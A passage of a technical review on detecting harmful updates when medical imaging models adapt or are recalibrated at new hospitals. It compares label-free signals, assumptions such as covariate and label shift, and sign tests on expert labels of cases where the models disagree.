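*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) notes that a model usually works normally for a long time before something goes wrong. This delays any alarm based on the running error, because the earlier low errors hold the average down. Suppose the error is 10% at first, then jumps to 30%, and the alarm threshold is 15%. If the jump comes after 100 good batches, the running error passes the threshold 34 batches later. After 900 good batches, it takes about 300, even without the correction for limited data. Restarting the average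 periodically would help, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

Slow changes are also hard to detect. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, gradually added more noise to small photographs and monitored a fixed model. The model's running error crossed the permitted level at step 600, but the label-free monitor of Schirmer and colleagues never raised an alarm during the test.

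Zhang and colleagues' own monitor needs an expert to label one image per step. A stronger network labels 15 more, and the expert's labels are used to correct for that network's average error. This monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with step 800 for one that used only the expert's labels. It needs no assumption about uncertainty, but it had used about 760 expert labels by then. Zhang and colleagues leave adapting models to future work.

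Most of these guarantees also assume that the images are independent. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a betting test to the errors in forecasts of quantities such as electricity use. In a simulation with no harmful change, the test raised false alarms in two or three of 60 runs when the data were independent, but in 58 or 59 when consecutive forecasts shared most of their target values. Neighboring slices of one patient's scan are similarly related, so a hospital should probably treat each patient, not each slice, as one observation.

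### Comparing with the source instead of the unadapted model

The alarm tests whether the model in use has become much worse than the unadapted model was at the original site. To judge an update, however, a hospital needs to know whether the adapted model is worse than the unadapted one on the hospital's own scans. The table shows four invented cases with a source error of 10% and a tolerance of five percentage points, and it ignores the corrections.

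| Error at the new site, unadapted | Error at the new site, adapted | Effect of the update | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 22% | Helped | Yes |
| 20% | 12% | Helped | No |
| 9% | 14% | Harmed | No |
| 12% | 20% | Harmed | Yes |

Even a monitor that knew the true errors would give these answers. The first row resembles an experiment by Schirmer and colleagues with steadily increasing noise. Tent had a lower error than the unadapted model throughout the harder part of the stream, but the alarm still sounded once the noise became severe. The alarm was correct for their purpose of deciding when a model needs retraining. But a hospital that responded to the alarm by restoring the delivered weights would have made its predictions worse.

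The third row is silent degradation. None of the tests counted how often it happened, so the monitor's missed-harm rate for updates is unknown.

Running a second copy of the monitor on the unadapted model would not show whether adaptation helped. Each copy gives only a lower bound on error, and the model with the higher bound may still have the lower error. The assumption was also least reliable for the unadapted model.

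Han and colleagues recommend keeping the unadapted model running for comparison. When they added a lasting change to their data, an alarm on the unadapted model's errors sounded in 28 of 45 runs within 960 steps. The same alarm on the adapted model's errors never sounded, because the model had quickly adjusted to the change. But their monitor uses the true value after each forecast, which a hospital without labels doesn't have.

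### Monitors in medical imaging

No published trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run one of these risk monitors on a medical imaging model while it adapted. The closest work monitors fixed models. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) evaluates label-free monitoring of chest X-rays and separates changes that a monitor can detect from those that do harm. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025) uses an ensemble to judge a commercial system's answers about bleeding in the brain case by case, and suggests that the method could also track the system's performance over time.

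Routine practice is less advanced. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release. They want hospitals to test separately for changes in the data and losses of performance, but the entropy test cannot distinguish between the two. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe monitoring at the Mayo Clinic, which has put 17 of its own algorithms into radiology practice, and note that there are few other reports of practical experience.

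## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the nine cases. Disagreement has two rows because dropout versions of one model and a line through many models have different requirements. For each signal, the last column counts the accepted updates that were harmful.

| Case | What is compared | Unit judged | Labels needed beforehand | Medical images in the tests | Recalibration in the tests | Harmful among accepted |
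|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Confidence of the models | Site | None | Yes | Yes | 5 of 9 |
| Disagreement, AETTA | One model and its dropout versions | Stream, batch by batch | None | No | No | |
| Disagreement, line | Agreement among many models at two sites | Site | Original images | Yes | Yes, on photographs | 0 of 19 |
| Before and after | Masks from the two models | Scan | 20 or more scans | Yes | No | 46 of 100 (heart), 27 of 51 (prostate) |
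| Organ shape | A mask and known anatomy | Scan | Reference masks | Yes | No | |
| Reverse classification accuracy | A mask and reference scans | Scan | Reference scans with masks | Yes | No | |
| Failure detection | Several masks of one scan | Scan | Training data for extra networks | Yes | No | |
| Release rule | Confidence, mask size, pieces and appearance | Site | None | Yes | Yes | 0 of 2 (masks), 4 of at most 13 (classifiers) |
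| Thirteen scores | Many adapted classifiers | Site | Original images for four scores | Yes | No | 94 of 143 |
| Stream alarm | Running error and original error | Stream | 1,000 original images | No | No | |

A blank means that nobody counted the harmful updates the signal accepted, not that there were none. Most tests of shape, reverse classification accuracy and failure detection scored the masks of one model at a time, so there was no update to accept. The tests of AETTA and the stream alarm used adapted models but measured something else.

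The filled cells also can't be ranked against each other, because they measure harm differently. Wang and colleagues count any drop in a scan's Dice score, while each of the 94 harmful choices lowered balanced accuracy on a whole test set. The zero for the line is probably based on averages over many networks.

The direct evidence on the hospital's question comes from one small study by Gu and colleagues. It is the only source of counts from medical models with recalibration among the candidates, and those counts cover only entropy and the release rule. The segmentation results are from single runs. Gu and colleagues also assigned images individually, so slices from one patient could fall in both the adaptation set and the test set.

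### The same scans with two sets of labels

Suppose a hospital recalibrates a pneumonia classifier and runs both versions on 1,000 chest X-rays. The models agree on 920, and all of those answers are right. The unadapted model calls the other 80 pneumonia, and the recalibrated model calls them healthy. Two explanations fit:

- The new scanner makes healthy lungs look denser. The 80 patients are healthy, and recalibration raised accuracy from 92% to 100%.
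- The scanner is no different, but the hospital treats more pneumonia. Recalibration subtracted real signs of disease. The 80 patients are ill, and accuracy fell from 100% to 92%.

The images and predictions are the same in both cases, so entropy, disagreement and every other label-free signal are the same too. Any fixed rule that uses only these signals makes the same decision in both cases and is wrong in one of them, no matter how many unlabeled scans are collected.

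Labels from the original hospital are not enough to determine a model's accuracy on new images. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, even with perfect knowledge of the original data and the new images, the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier can be determined only if some assumption leaves a single possible relation between the new images and their labels. Suppose two relations remain possible, and take a classifier that, wherever they differ, gives an answer less likely under the first than under the second. Its error is higher under the first relation, but the data fit both.

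Two common assumptions show how much is at stake. Covariate shift means that the same image would have the same diagnosis at both sites. Label shift means that each diagnosis looks the same at both sites and only its frequency changes. In an invented example, the original hospital has 1,000 patients:

| | Clear signs | Borderline | No signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill (200) | 120 | 80 | 0 |
| Healthy (800) | 0 | 120 | 680 |

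The new hospital's 1,000 scans include 300 with clear signs, 275 borderline and 425 with no signs. The unadapted model classifies borderline scans as healthy, and an update makes it classify them as ill.

| Assumption | Ill among the 275 borderline | Accuracy, unadapted | Accuracy, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 110 | 89.0% | 83.5% |
| Label shift | 200 | 80.0% | 92.5% |

The update does harm under covariate shift, where 40% of borderline patients are still ill. It helps under label shift, where half of all the new patients must be ill to produce this mix of scans. Garg and colleagues give a similar example with two overlapping bell curves and state that the two assumptions imply different errors for every classifier. This claim is slightly too strong because of a sign error in the derivation. If the classes were equally common at the original site, a threshold midway between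 the two curves has the same error under both assumptions. The general result does not depend on that example.

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) extends the argument to prediction sets, which are lists of possible diagnoses meant to include the right one with a chosen probability. Useful guarantees for every class again require a restriction on how images relate to labels.

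### Why label-free estimates often work anyway

An impossibility result covers the worst case, and nobody chooses real scanners to make a signal fail. Garg and colleagues also propose a practical estimate, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC). If a model is wrong on 10% of labeled original images, ATC finds the confidence level that 10% of those images fall below. If 18% of the new images fall below the same level, the estimated error on the new images is 18%.

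On corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, the entropy version of ATC was off by an average of 3.87 points. On Living-17, a set of photographs of living things, it was off by 4.21 points when the new images showed the same subtypes as the training images and by 11.39 when the subtypes were new. A hospital that sees unfamiliar forms of a disease could have the same problem and might not be able to detect it from the confidence scores alone.

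*(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) takes a more cautious approach and computes an upper bound on the error. It trains a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on the original data and disagree with it as much as possible on the new data. Suppose the model's original error is 8%, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of the original images and 25% of the new ones. Ignoring sampling error, the new error is at most 8 + (25 − 3) = 30%, provided that the model's disagreement with the true labels grows no more than its disagreement with the critic. This assumption is plausible because the critic is trained to disagree with the model on the new data and the true labels are not, but a hospital cannot check it without labels. A bound of 30% would also rarely show which of two models is better if their error rates differ by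 only a few points.

### What each signal takes for granted

| Signal | Assumption | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | The more confident model is right more often | An update that makes wrong answers confident |
| Disagreement, AETTA | Dropout versions make different mistakes, and classes are about equally common | A shift that misleads every version alike, or a rare disease |
| Disagreement, line | Accuracy and agreement change in the same way between sites | An adaptation method that reverses the trend in accuracy but not in agreement |
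| Before and after | Larger or more scattered edits do more harm | A scanner change so large that the right correction is also large |
| Organ shape | Correct masks resemble the training masks | Diseased anatomy, or an error that preserves the shape |
| Reverse classification accuracy | A correct mask transfers well to the reference scans | A scanner unlike the one behind the references |
| Failure detection | Networks disagree where they are wrong, equally so before and after the update | A shift or update that misleads them all |
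| Release rule | A better mask is more confident, of the expected size and better looking | Different cropping, or an update that smooths bad masks |
| Thirteen scores | Varies; InfoMax, for example, favors equally common classes | A change in the patient mix |
| Stream alarm | Any rise in flagged but correct answers is no larger than the share of unflagged errors | A harmless change that makes correct answers uncertain |

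Some studies state their assumptions. Lee and colleagues, for example, define adaptation in terms of covariate shift and place conditions on dropout.

The reasonable assumption depends partly on where the labels come from. Dombrowski and colleagues distinguish tasks in which the image determines the label from tasks in which the label determines the image. An expert who outlines a liver works from the image, so covariate shift is a natural assumption. Pneumonia changes how the lungs look, so label shift is more natural when the only change is that a hospital sees more pneumonia. A new scanner may fit neither assumption, because it can change how the same disease looks and produce images unlike any at the original site.

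Garg and colleagues show that either assumption can hold for a model's internal features instead of the raw image, as long as the features keep everything relevant to the label. Recalibration is supposed to restore the original relation between features and labels. A signal that relies on this relation afterward therefore assumes that the recalibration worked.

Schirmer and colleagues call for label-free diagnostics that detect violations of their alarm's assumption. These could catch some violations, but the X-ray example shows that none can catch them all. Information from outside the images may be more useful. If a hospital has just replaced its scanner and its patients still come from the same clinics, it has some reason to favor the first explanation of those 80 X-rays.

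### When several signals agree

Requiring several signals to agree is much safer than relying on one if their mistakes are unrelated, but it can do harm if those mistakes share a cause.

Suppose each of three signals passes 30% of harmful updates. If their errors are independent, all three pass a harmful update 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time. Now suppose a quarter of harmful updates make masks smoother and more confident, and all three signals pass every one of these. If each signal independently passes about 6.7% of the remaining harmful updates, its overall rate is still 30%, but all three now pass about 25% of harmful updates.

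| Rule | Harmful updates passed | Other updates passed | Harm among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 30% | 80% | 14% |
| All three, independent errors | 2.7% | 51% | 2% |
| All three, shared cause | 25% | 51% | 17% |

With the shared cause, requiring agreement raises harm among accepted from 14% to 17%. The two extra signals reject many good updates but few of the harmful ones. (The table assumes that wrong rejections are independent. If the signals all rejected the same good updates, 80% of the good ones would still pass and harm among accepted would be about 12%.)

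Many of the signals share a cause of error. Entropy, InfoMax, AETTA and the stream alarm all use probabilities from the same network, so overconfidence can make all of them wrong. A shape score and a visual judge use different information, but both may rate a smooth outline highly even when it is in the wrong place.

A low correlation between two signals does not prove that their errors are independent. On the prostate scans, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.03 between prediction fragmentation and entropy. This suggests that the two signals measure different things, but neither predicted which scans' Dice scores would fall. To know whether combining them helps, researchers would have to count how many harmful updates pass both checks. Gu and colleagues could have made such a count with their 26 harmful segmentation candidates, but they report only each rule's final choices.

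### How common harm is to begin with

The earlier formula for harm among accepted has a simpler form in odds:

odds of harm among accepted = odds of harm among all updates × (m / a)

As before, m is the missed-harm rate, and a is the share of the other updates that the signal accepts. The ratio m / a describes the signal, and the odds on the right describe the setting where the hospital uses it. A ratio of 1 means the signal is no better than accepting updates at random.

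On the heart scans, adaptation made 135 cases worse and left 95 as good or better. Among the 100 cases that the router accepted for adaptation, 46 got worse and 54 did not. The odds of harm among accepted cases were therefore (46/54) / (135/95), or 0.60, times the overall odds, so the signal was of some use. On the prostate scans, the split was 45 to 48 overall and 27 to 24 among accepted cases, which gives a ratio of 1.2. These ratios are approximate because the accepted cases received fewer adaptation steps, but they show why the percentages of accepted cases that got worse, 46% and 53%, mean little without the overall rates.

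Suppose a hospital wants at most 5% of accepted updates to be harmful, and its signal accepts 80% of harmless updates. If 10% of all updates are harmful, the signal can accept up to 38% of the harmful ones and still meet that limit. If 60% are harmful, as with recalibration in the ten segmentation transfers, it can accept only 2.8% of them. So a signal that is good enough where harm is rare can be far too weak for recalibrating segmentation models.

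A vendor that reports a low harm rate should also report how many of all the updates it tried were harmful. Even then, the ratio may differ at a new hospital, because the kinds of harmful update may differ.

### Labeling only the cases where the models disagree

The repair that needs the fewest expert labels is to have experts label a few cases on which the unadapted and adapted models disagree. Labeling the other cases adds nothing to the comparison of accuracy, as the earlier identity showed. If the models disagree on 8% of scans, experts would have to label about 250 randomly chosen scans to include 20 disagreements. The hospital can instead run both models on all its scans and have experts label 20 drawn at random from those on which the models disagree.

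For a yes-or-no diagnosis, exactly one model is right in each of these cases. Suppose experts side with the unadapted model in 15 of the 20. If the models were equally good, each case would be like a coin toss, and the chance of 15 or more for the unadapted model would be

(15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ = 0.021

The numbers in parentheses are the number of ways to get each total from 15 to 20. This is a one-sided sign test, and the result is good evidence of harm. With 14 of 20, the probability would be 0.058, just above the usual limit of 0.05.

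The same labels also give an estimate of the loss. If the models disagree on 8% of scans, the estimated change in accuracy is 0.08 × (0.25 − 0.75), a loss of four percentage points. The 95% interval for the experts' preference runs from 51% to 91%, so the loss could be between about 0.1 and 6.6 points.

With 20 labels, the test reliably detects only clear differences. It finds harm about 80% of the time if the unadapted model is right in 80% of all disagreements, but only 25% of the time if that model is right in 65%. Failing to find significant harm is therefore a poor reason to release an update. A cautious hospital would release the update only if at least 15 of the 20 labels favored the adapted model.

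For segmentation, experts can look at the two masks in random order, without knowing which model produced which, and choose the better one. This is much faster than drawing a new mask, but it measures the experts' preference rather than Dice. The check also doesn't determine a classifier's AUROC, which can change even when every yes-or-no answer stays the same.

The check also has several blind spots:

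- **Shared errors.** Both models can be wrong on the cases where they agree, so the better one may still be unfit for use. In a prostate cancer test by Gu and colleagues, Tent raised AUROC from 0.479 to 0.508, an improvement to roughly the level of guessing. Their system can refuse to release such a model if the hospital sets a minimum score.
- **Severity.** The test gives a missed cancer the same weight as a false alarm.
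- **Rare patients.** Twenty cases may include nobody from a small group that the update harms.
- **Related cases.** Ten neighboring slices of one patient's scan are not ten independent observations.
- **Repeated tries.** If a hospital tests five useless updates on separate samples and allows a 5% error each time, the chance that at least one passes is 23%.
- **Later changes.** Under continual adaptation, the result applies only to the version that the experts checked.

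### Medical studies with a few labels

The closest medical studies labeled ordinary samples instead of images on which the models disagreed. When Gu and colleagues chose classifiers using 12 or so labeled images, requiring a gain over the unadapted model led to fewer harmful replacements than taking the highest AUROC. It also reduced the largest loss of AUROC from 0.343 to 0.184. This supports comparing the two models directly. But if two models disagree on 10% of images, a random dozen contains only about one such image.

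Very small samples can also hide a gain. In another test by Gu and colleagues, adapting a U-Net that outlines the spleen raised its Dice score by 0.028 on two labeled scans. The system required a gain of 0.05, so it kept the unadapted model, although the adapted one was substantially better on ten other scans.

The few-label results of Xiong and colleagues are less relevant here because they come from choosing among more than a thousand candidates. CODA, Kay and colleagues' method for choosing which images to label, is closer to labeling only disagreements. With fewer than 100 labels, it found a model within one percentage point of the best in more than 80% of its tasks. None of this evidence concerns recalibration, and no published study appears to have tested disagreement-only labeling on a medical imaging model before and after recalibration.
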